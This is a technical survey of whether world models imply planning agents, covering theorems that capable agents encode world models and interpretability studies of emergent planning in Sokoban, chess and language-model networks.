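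Recordings can also mislead a planner about actions that need a skilled follow-up. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) considers data from a few excellent players and many poor ones. If most people who sacrifice a piece in chess then mishandle the attack, a predictor correctly forecasts that sacrifices lose. A planner relying on that forecast would avoid even sacrifices it could follow up well.

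Sometimes a model barely learns the effects of actions. If the experts it learns from nearly always do the same thing in a given situation, it can predict the next state from the situation and ignore the action. In *AnyGoal*, Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested for this by keeping the situation fixed and swapping in other actions. Predictions changed less where the experts' behaviour was more uniform. A model trained on recordings of an agent pushing a block did badly when the new goal was to avoid the block, even though this required only familiar movements. Part of the difficulty came from learning from images, since models given exact positions instead could handle avoidance, but they still did worse on new tasks that involved contact with objects. To address this, *OnlineWM* (2026) describes a system that requests new interactions from a simulator where its predictions are weak,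 and trains the model to capture what actions cause.

### Which predictions have to be right

Several experiments have compared predictive accuracy with success at planning. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal while irrelevant objects move around. They created models by adding noise to chosen parts of perfect predictions. Two of these models differed by only 1% in total error, but the planner succeeded 97% of the time using the one with noise only on the irrelevant objects, and 37% of the time using the one with noise on the agent, key and door as well. Across 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of only −0.25 with success, compared with −0.84 for error on the variables that mattered to the task. When the researchers changed the task so that a previously meaningless colour marked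 the correct goal, the ranking of models reversed. A model trained without a task in mind may therefore be accurate enough for one objective but not another.

That study controlled the errors by hand, but *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (Cheung and He, 2026) found a similar gap in trained models. Further training of LeWorldModel, a small model that plans towards goal images, cut its one-step error in a two-room task by 93%, but planning success fell by 0.7 points, which is within the noise. In a block-pushing task, the first round of extra training cut error by 32% and raised success by 4.4 points. Error kept falling over the 15 versions saved from that round onwards, but its correlation with success was near zero (−0.010). The tests could not detect gains smaller than about four points, so greater accuracy may still have helped a little.

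*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) reports that the least accurate of three versions of the same model reached 54% of distant goals, while the most accurate reached only 12%, though the versions also differed in how much of the past they used. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) traces the failures at long range to how the planner scored states, and argues that the model already contained the information the planner needed.

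Planning needs some accuracy, as the gain from the first round of extra training suggests. Besides having a low average error, the model has to predict the effects of unusual actions correctly and be right about whatever the objective depends on, for as many steps as the plan covers. Search will find many of the remaining mistakes, so the planner also needs some sign of where the predictions are unreliable. *World-in-World* (2025) reported a consistent result for video models, where control over the predicted scene mattered more for task success than visual quality did.

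If "accurate" includes all of this, the second premise still holds with small additions, since the checks and penalties are easy to implement. But the first premise is then harder to satisfy, because a network can predict recordings very well without learning such a model. Confounding is the hardest part of this problem to solve, since no amount of search over the hospital's records would show that the drug saves lives.

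## Does skilled agency imply a world model, or a world model imply agency?

Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that can achieve many different goals must have learned an accurate world model. This does not prove the converse, that a system with an accurate world model is already an agent or nearly one, though the two claims are easy to confuse. The proof is relevant to some premises of the argument from world models to planning agents, but it can't establish the conclusion, because that argument infers agency from a world model.

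### From regulators to robust agents

The best-known early result is the good regulator theorem. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) considered a regulator that responds to the states of a system, as a control tower responds to the positions of aircraft. They called a regulator optimal if it made outcomes as predictable as possible, measured by entropy, and proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state with the same action. If a regulator sometimes responded to the same state with actions that had different outcomes, it could make outcomes more predictable by favouring the action whose outcome is already more common, so it would not be optimal. If several actions have the same outcome in that state, the simplest regulator uses only one of them.

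Conant and Ashby called the resulting function from states to actions a model of the system. This is a weak sense of "model", because the function can be constant. If a bolt keeps a door shut in any weather, a device that always bolts the door is an optimal regulator, but its behaviour contains no information about the weather. The theorem also allows optimal regulators that are not models even in this sense, though they are unnecessarily complicated.

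Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a result closer to the claim in the older theorem's title. Their agent must keep choosing well after its environment changes in known ways. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The proof reconstructs these causal relations from the agent's choices across a large set of changes, exactly if the choices are optimal and approximately if they are nearly optimal. However, it covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, such as a diagnosis.

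### Extracting probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues extended this approach to agents that change the world through their actions and must pursue new goals. The environment has a finite number of states and actions, its transition probabilities never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees the current state. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, and its depth n is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternative sequences, in which case completing any one of them counts as success.

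The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible agent succeeds 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 54% of the time.

The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Suppose the warehouse robot reaches the dock on 90% of its trips by the left route and can always return to the fork. Someone asks it to make ten such trips and offers two ways to succeed:

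- press button A first, then reach the dock on at most k trips;
- press button B first, then reach the dock on more than k trips.

The robot can't affect how many trips succeed, so it should bet on the more likely result. When k is 8, the chance of more than eight arrivals is 74%, so a competent robot presses B. When k is 9, the chance of more than nine arrivals is 35%, so it presses A. The switch at 9 out of 10 gives an estimated success rate of 0.9. With ten trips, a rate of 0.87 would produce the same switch, but more trips give a more precise estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

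A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point, but not far from the right one. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 9 or 10 but no earlier. Theorem 1 turns this into a general limit on the error of the extracted model:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5 and an agent with goal depth n = 201 and failure rate δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/200) = 0.05. A goal of this depth covers 100 attempts, because each attempt takes two subgoals and the initial bet takes one. If δ is 0.9, the limit rises to about 0.16, but it falls back to 0.05 at a depth of 2,001. So even an agent that usually fails must have learned accurate probabilities if its failure rate stays within δ on long enough goals.

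The guarantee is weaker for rare events. When P is 0.01, n is 201 and δ is 0, the error can be almost 0.01, so the agent may treat a one-in-a-hundred accident as nearly impossible.

The extracted probabilities describe what happens when the agent itself acts, which the hospital's records did not show. An agent that learned from those records to withhold the drug would not be competent in the theorem's sense. Nayebi (2026) makes this causal reading precise in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, the agent's choices reveal approximately what each action would cause, but generally not what would have happened on the same occasion under a different action.

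### Narrow and imperfect agents

Theorem 2 covers agents that pursue only immediate goals, meaning goals that the next state must satisfy. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no bounds on any transition probability. If the robot goes left when told to reach the dock in one step, an observer learns only that left is at least as likely to succeed as right. The chances of success could be 0.9 for left and 0.7 for right, or 0.02 and 0.01. The proof considers a world in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal whatever the probabilities are, so the agent's choices contain no information about them.

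An agent that is skilled at one long-term task falls between these cases. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, calculated how much an observer learns from a policy that is optimal for a single reward function. With n now standing for the number of states and m for the number of actions, there are mⁿ possible policies that assign one action to each state. If the observer begins with no idea of the transition probabilities, each policy is equally likely to be the best, so finding out which one is best provides

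log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits

In a world with 20 states and five actions, a policy that picks one action for each state takes about 46 bits to specify, whereas a full description of the world takes 1,900 independent probabilities. A chess program's superb play therefore doesn't imply that it knows anything beyond chess.

Richens and colleagues tested their method in random worlds of that size, on agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. Every agent failed completely on some goals, so Theorem 1's guarantee didn't cover them, but a simplified version of the method worked anyway. As goal depth rose from 10 to 600, the average error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 for agents with 10,000 steps of experience, but only from 0.171 to 0.155 for agents with 500. Most of the 500-step agents' remaining error probably came from their own faulty models, because the method recovers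 an agent's mistaken beliefs if the agent plans well on a faulty model.

These agents were model-based, meaning that each one learned transition probabilities and planned with them. The experiment shows that the extraction method, which used only the agents' choices, works even when the agents are imperfect. It does not test whether an agent built without a model learns one.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question how often a real agent could meet the theorem's condition. They prove that, for any fixed failure rate below 100%, an agent that is not optimal and chooses deterministically from its goal and the current state will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This does not refute the original proof, which requires the agent to be competent on only a small set of goals. But it suggests that real agents have accurate models of some parts of the world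 and poor models of others.

Lu and colleagues therefore certify one transition at a time. This reduced the guaranteed error from 5.31% to 0.67% in their tests at a goal depth of 100, although certification first needs a reliable estimate of the true probability. They then placed a key and a door at certified transitions in a maze of 625 states, and the agent took nearly optimal routes to them. When they placed a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops.

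### Randomness and hidden states

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but the result then requires δ to be below one half. An agent that settles every bet by tossing a coin wins half the time, which is at least half as often as the best possible agent. It therefore meets the standard for δ = 0.5, even though its choices reveal nothing about the environment.

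Cifuentes also shows that simpler bets are enough for agents that do not choose at random. Suppose the robot can succeed either by reaching the dock on r trips in a row or by failing on a single trip. It should prefer the run of successes as long as 0.9ʳ exceeds 0.1, which holds up to r = 21. An observer who sees an optimal robot switch at 22 can conclude that the true chance of arrival is between 0.897 and 0.901.

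The extension to hidden states is less informative than it appears. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states, and an agent can achieve such a goal without knowing it has. Cifuentes points out that after the first bet, moving at random is an optimal way to achieve these goals, so the agent only needs to know which bet is more likely to succeed. A penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know the transition probabilities.

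Nayebi handles hidden states differently, using bets about future observations. The agent only needs to perform well on average. An agent that does so must have a memory that distinguishes between histories with sufficiently different predictions, but only where the tasks test those distinctions.

### A model without a goal

None of these results shows that a world model is an agent. An exact table of the 2,000 transition probabilities for the 20-state world would satisfy the definition of a world model with no error. But the table has no input for a goal and no output for an action, so it cannot choose actions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a working system with a similar division, in which a language model is trained to simulate environments and the policy is a separate component. The project also explores combining the two.

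Richens and colleagues describe the relation between model, goal and policy as a triangle in which any two determine the third. The warehouse robot illustrates each case, assuming that it chooses well and that only arrivals and broken crates can matter to it:

| Given | Inferred | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model and goal | Policy, by planning | The left route reaches the dock more often, so a robot that only has to arrive should go left. |
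| Policy and model | Goal, by inverse reinforcement learning | The robot goes right, so a broken crate must cost it at least two thirds as much as an arrival is worth. |
| Policy and goal | Model, by the extraction method | A robot that only has to arrive goes left, so the left route must reach the dock at least as often. |

A single choice by an agent usually gives an observer only an inequality. The observer needs to see the agent act in several environments to determine its goal fully, and under several goals to determine its model. The agent's competence also matters. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs badly, an observer can construct a false model in which its behaviour looks competent.

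A model alone determines neither the goal nor the policy. This fits the second premise of the short-step argument, which adds an objective and a search. Richens and Everitt support that premise by proving a theorem in the other direction, that a causal model contains enough information to determine good policies for any given objective, and that small errors in the model cause only small losses. But the objective has to be given, and the theorem does not address how much computation it takes to find the policies.

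The results also suggest a way for a system to acquire a model and goal-directed behaviour together. Training an agent on many tasks encourages it to learn a general model, which could then help with tasks it never practised. Such an agent already takes in goals and acts on them, so its agency does not come from the model, whereas a network trained only to predict does not start with this ability.

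### Encoding a model without running it

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan. Zhu likewise notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model.

Suppose an engineer runs a planner in advance for every bet in the extraction method, stores the best first action for each, and deletes the planner and its model. The stored list, an extreme case of an amortised policy, gives the same action for each bet as the planner did, so an observer can extract the same probabilities from it. But looking up an action doesn't involve predicting or comparing outcomes.

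One objection is that a general agent could not store all its answers. In the 20-state world, there are more than 2⁴⁰⁰ ways to specify a goal with two alternatives of two subgoals each. An agent that handled them all would have to compute its answers from something much more compact, and running a world model is an obvious way to do that. This makes planning more plausible in very general agents, but they could still use learned shortcuts to choose good actions without predicting the results.

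Behaviour can also understate how good an agent's world model is. An agent with an excellent model and a poor planner would make bad bets, so the extraction method could miss information that a probe of the agent's activations might find. To learn whether a network runs its model to choose actions, researchers have to examine its internal computation, as some have done with game-playing networks.

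## Do game-playing networks learn to plan without being given a planner?

At least one network does. Researchers examined the internals of a small network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and found that it plans routes for the boxes before moving them, although nobody gave it a world model or a search algorithm. A larger chess network also computes future moves before choosing one, but it learned from the output of a search program. Both cases are relevant to the premise that training or developers will supply the search and the objective that turn a world model into a planner.

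### Learning Sokoban by trial and error

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares on a walled grid. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable long before the failure becomes obvious. Memorising the right move for every position is impractical, because even an empty 8×8 area allows over 38 million arrangements of a player and four boxes, and every level has its own walls and targets.

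Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban with model-free reinforcement learning, which has no separate component for predicting the next state. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost a little for every step. Its memory was a grid aligned with the board, and information could pass between neighbouring squares. The network had three layers and ran them three times before each move.

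After a billion steps of practice, the network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. I2A, a network with built-in forward simulation, solved 84%, and a network with a built-in standard planning algorithm solved 56%. The first network had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set of levels when it had to wait up to ten steps before its first move. Seeing the same position again should not have helped a network that simply recalled a stored response to each position.

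Guez and colleagues took these results as signs of planning, but they deliberately defined planning by behaviour. Later researchers examined what the network computes.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of a network of this kind. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would later step there and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and in which direction. Both did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the board. Unlike Othello-GPT's probes, these recovered future moves.

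Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes changed before the player moved. In some levels, the network first laid out an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the team held the player still for five steps, the routes predicted what the player later did with steadily increasing accuracy.

To test whether the network used these routes, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally, the network took the short route. They then edited its activations to mark the short route as one it would never use and to mark the first square of the long route with the direction to move. With edits to the last layer, the network took the long route in 98.8% of levels where the player had to walk and 80.6% of levels where it had to push a box. With random edits of similar size, it took the long route in 27.8% and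 4.1% of these levels, respectively.

Those levels were handmade and simple. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on difficult standard levels. The probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Editing the planned direction of a box changed its movement as intended in 49.3% of cases. The edits seemed to fail mainly when the new direction would have trapped the box. The success rate was 82.5% when success in any of the three alternative directions counted.

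### How the network builds a route

A probe can show that a plan exists without showing how the network made it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of the process through the network's weights. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers identified 59 as path channels, which store future moves. For example, a high value in a "right" channel means the player will push a box on that square to the right. Some channels mainly cover the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes planned for the same square at different times.

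The network builds a route with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies in the same way at every square:

1. Some kernels detect boxes, targets and the player, and activate short pieces of path beside them.
2. Extension kernels lengthen these pieces one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so paths tend to turn only when they can't continue.
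3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. The extension kernels carry these back along the path, which erases the steps leading to a dead end.
4. When paths in different directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one wins.

Building a path from both ends saves time. If a box is eight squares from its target and each piece of path grows by one square per round, the two pieces meet after four rounds, while a single piece would need eight. The extension kernels contain part of a world model in the narrow sense, because they encode where a push in each direction takes a box.

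The researchers tested the role of the path channels by erasing what those channels had stored from the previous step, while letting the network recompute them from the current board. This cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of them still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

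The researchers watched the pruning in a level where a path growing backward from the target ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall to an earlier junction, and a different branch grew from there and joined the path from the box. When the researchers made the activations at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through it. Across 512 levels, this kind of edit to the long-term channels prevented pruning in 85.1% of cases. Editing the short-term channels, where negative activations also have other uses, prevented it in only 48.9%.

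The competition between paths also depends on particular connections. In a level with two equally good routes, the network normally settled on one within a few steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The connections behind this competition appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four networks trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels.

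Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers extend it to larger boards. The network was trained only on 10×10 boards, and they had to replace its final layers, which fit only that size, before it could run on larger ones. It solved a 20×20 version of one level but failed on the 40×40 version because activation faded along the longer paths. If each square passed on 90% of the activation, for example, only 4% would remain after 30 squares. Making the weights 20% larger would raise the 90% to 108%, and the signal would no longer fade. When the researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain the network's memory by a constant, the network solved the 40×40 level. The paper's main text gives this constant as 1.4, but its appendix reports success at 1.2 and shows the plan stuck in a loop at 1.4.

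The account does not yet explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly sometimes changes the chosen plan.

### Pausing before the first push

The network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, reports that half of these loops begin within the first four steps of a level. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues found that the loops give the network time to improve its plan. At the start of a loop, the plan scored 51% on a measure of how well it predicted later moves, compared with 68% at the same point in other games. It then improved by 0.96 points per step, compared with 0.60 outside loops.

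Two experiments support this explanation. Making the network wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. The researchers also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. These networks often stood still instead of circling, but the total time they spent standing still or circling stayed about the same.

Six extra steps of computation raised the original network's solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 4.7%. When run without the extra computation on levels that required it, the network pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Reinforcement learning had therefore produced both a way to plan and a tendency to delay irreversible moves while the plan was poor.

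### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies its policy network without the tree search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move. It has 109 million parameters and a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

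The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one of them, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' turns. If the network looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight to g6.

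For the first test, the team made a small change to each puzzle, such as adding a pawn, that spoiled the winning move but had little effect on the weaker network's output. They then copied the activations for a single square from the changed puzzle into the network's run on the original. In one middle layer, copying the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's landing square and the square the researchers had changed, the most influential one in each puzzle reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

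The second line of evidence concerns attention heads, which carry information between squares. One head often carries information from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. Deleting this link, one of about 1.5 million attention values, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. Stopping the heads that matched the third move's piece from carrying information away from that move's landing square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. These heads seem to help work out what the piece would do after it landed there.

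A simple probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on an untrained copy.

These results come from an unusual set of positions. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because it captured a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the rest. The study therefore shows that Leela looks ahead in some sharp tactical positions, but it doesn't establish how often Leela does so in ordinary play.

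*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using 2,200 seven-move puzzles for the longest sequences. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. Their accuracy for the seventh move was low, but still better than on an untrained network. The fifth move's landing square affected the choice of first move strongly in some kinds of puzzle and hardly at all in others, depending on which moves landed on the same square. The attention head from the earlier study also carried information back from later moves when those moves fitted certain patterns.

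The network may have learned a general procedure that it reuses at different depths, or it may recognise familiar sequences of captures. Cruz says the study cannot show whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching.

Leela is also a less direct example of planning from ordinary training than the Sokoban network. Its policy network learned to match the results of tree searches, so it learned from a planner's output, though it wasn't given the planner itself. It is an amortised policy, but it still looks ahead to some extent.

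### When the right move loses

A network can compute a good move and still output a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted Leela's intermediate activations into move probabilities to see which move the network would have played at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer favoured the right move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate.

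The network still showed the usual signs of look-ahead. The landing square of the third move mattered, and probes could recover the move. But 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network's later layers increasingly favoured safer play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counter this tendency, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

Leela also has an output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. A short program that tried both moves and compared the estimates would therefore nearly always have picked the better one. The network's internal computation does not fully replace an external search, even one that looks only one move ahead.

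### Do these networks search?

A network can represent a future move without searching, because it could extend one promising line of play without comparing it with alternatives. To test for search, researchers can check whether the activations represent competing options, whether those options are scored by where they lead, and whether altering the scores changes the network's behaviour.

| Evidence | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network |
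|---|---|---|
| Rival options | Yes, two routes for a box can be active at once | Probably, in puzzles with two good first moves |
| Scores based on results | Partly: obstacles weaken a route and targets strengthen it | Suggested, but not established |
| Scores determine the action | Usually | Often, but later layers can override them |

Taufeeque and colleagues concluded in 2024, with low confidence, that the Sokoban network did not search. They had looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. The extra time the network needed for a level also did not track the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. The 2025 study found competing routes and the connections that select between them, which removes part of the reason for the earlier conclusion.

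The scores are still crude. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly built routes, 13 and 7 squares long, each two squares short of the target. It chose the longer one, although it loses points for every step. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to favour whichever route connects first or most strongly. Routes normally grow from scratch at the same speed, so this usually selects the shorter one.

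Breadth-first search, a textbook algorithm, works in a similar way. It explores all routes one step at a time and stops when one reaches the goal. The first route to arrive is the shortest, so the algorithm never has to calculate and compare lengths. By that standard, the Sokoban network performs a simple search for box routes, because it extends alternative routes, removes those that hit obstacles and keeps one that connects a box to a target. There is much less evidence that it compares complete solutions to a level. The 2025 paper goes further and calls the network a mesa-optimizer, a label that also depends on whether the network has an objective of its own.

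The case for search in Leela is weaker. Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play in each puzzle and did not examine whether the network compares lines. Cruz tested this with 609 puzzles in which Leela gave two first moves about equal probability. Disrupting the square where one line's third move lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. A network that compares the results of the two lines should behave this way, but the test covered only a narrow set of puzzles with two options.

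In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke a Leela network's computation into simpler features and traced which ones supported each candidate move. The network processed different candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways. This could be part of a search, but any policy network has to score every legal move, and it could do so from the current position alone.

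The result can be uneven. In one of their examples, White could give checkmate at once, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different check 35.8%. The researchers traced the error to features that put too much weight on defence around one pawn. A search that looked even one move ahead and recognised checkmate would have found the mate.

### What the two games share

In Sokoban and chess, the player sees the whole position and the rules never change. A Sokoban push always has the same effect, and a chess player knows the opponent's legal replies. Success is easy to define, and a computer can easily generate practice. The Sokoban network studied in 2024 and 2025 trained for 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. Someone running a business or doing scientific research usually has incomplete information, less chance to practise and no agreed way to score the outcome.

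Nobody programmed either network to plan, but people designed both in ways that suit their games and help with planning. In Sokoban, what happens on a square depends mostly on its neighbours, and the network passes information between neighbours. When Guez and colleagues replaced its grid-shaped memory with a flat one, the solve rate after a billion steps was 74% instead of 99%. A simpler network with flat memory also did not benefit from extra waiting time. Leela's input includes the squares a piece could reach in one move from each square.

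Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban and in a network playing a simplified Pac-Man. They say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. These studies show that training can produce a search procedure that nobody programmed, but not that it usually does.

They also provide little evidence about networks trained purely to predict the world. The Sokoban network learned from rewards for solving levels, and Leela learned from searches aimed at winning. In both cases, people chose the goal, and training favoured actions that served it.

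## Do language models plan ahead internally?

Language models are closer to pure predictors than the Sokoban and chess networks are, since they are trained mostly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in existing text. They also write one token at a time, so they could produce fluent text without looking further ahead. Experiments show that some models still choose a word in advance, usually a few words ahead, and write towards it. Researchers call this latent planning because it happens in the model's activations and not in written reasoning, which can serve as a form of search.

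### Predictable words and planned words

A probe that recovers future words from a model's activations does not show that the model is planning. Suppose a model is writing the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably recover the next several terms, because the current term determines them, but the model only has to add two each time. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use this example in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* to criticize studies that treat successful probing as evidence of planning.

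Hanna and Ameisen also tested one such finding. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the end of the request. The probes did well on Llama-3 8B. They then replaced those activations, at every layer, with activations from another request that had led to a different animal. If the activations had determined the choice, the second animal should have appeared. It appeared in less than 10% of cases for every model, and the original animal usually stayed. The sentences also showed little sign of preparation for a particular animal, since a phrase like "small, curious" suits many animals besides a fox.

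Hanna and Ameisen therefore say that a model plans only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to output a particular word or concept at least two tokens later.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

When a model completes "The capital of Texas", it may represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would satisfy the first condition. The second condition probably fails, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was. A model must meet the second condition to count as planning, because the words before the target are the actions it chooses.

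### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence for both conditions comes from a 2025 experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features (patterns of activation that each stand for a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. This suggests that the model didn't just improvise the line and look for a rhyme at the end.

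They then edited these features. Suppressing the "rabbit" features led to the line "His hunger was a powerful habit", according to *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026). The edit changed the middle of the line as well as its end, removing the words "like a", which had set up a comparison with an animal. The researchers also injected words that didn't rhyme, such as "green". Across 25 poems, the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases.

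*Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) points out that the original researchers found planned-word features in only about half of their poems. Either their tools missed some features or the model sometimes improvised. Although "rabbit" and "habit" were active together, like the competing routes in the Sokoban network, the experiment does not show that Claude compared the lines each word would lead to.

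Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the test on a later and larger model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit several times. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the edited description into activations, and steered the model using the difference from the original. The model then wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and sometimes produced odd phrases such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Only the last two words of the "ferocious mouse" line differ from the original, so it is better evidence that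 the representation controls the rhyme than that the model prepares for it.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in five main sizes of the open model family Qwen-3, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their simplest test requires looking only one word past the next. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" if it is going to write "accountant". All five models usually wrote "a" where that was correct. Where "an" was correct, only the largest wrote it more than 80% of the time, and the two smallest always wrote "a". In a similar test about counting animals, small models got the number right but wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so their errors did not simply come from failing to work out the answers.

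In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for accountants was active before the model wrote the article, and it strengthened other features that promote "an". Setting such planning features to zero in cases that models had got right lowered the probability of a correct "an". Multiplying the features by five in cases that models had got wrong improved performance sharply, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Boosting random features did not help. Neither edit had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because models write "a" by default.

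The accountant feature might promote "an" directly, through simple association. But when the researchers repeated the edits while holding the model's other features fixed, the effects were much weaker, so the planning features act partly through intermediate steps. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where the researchers found similar planning.

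A probing study, *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), fits this account. Its probe used activations from the point where a model chooses between "a" and "an" to predict the following word, and its predictions agreed with the model's own top five at rates of up to about 90%. But without the editing experiments, this would be the same kind of evidence as the probe on 0, 2, 4, 6.

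The ability varies by task. On a Spanish version of the test, which required choosing between "el" and "la", the Qwen-3 models had few planning features, and editing them had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan separately for different tasks, starting with the common ones, rather than through one general mechanism.

### Choosing a rhyme without writing towards it

Writing a rhyming couplet calls for planning further ahead. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, features that track the approaching line break directed the model's attention back to the first line, and this carried over the sound it needed to match.

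The researchers then suppressed the original rhyme's features at the end of the first line and boosted those of another rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line the model wrote under this steering. They then had the model finish each line while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had shaped the steered line for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from the steered line than from the original, but it was equally likely to produce it from either.

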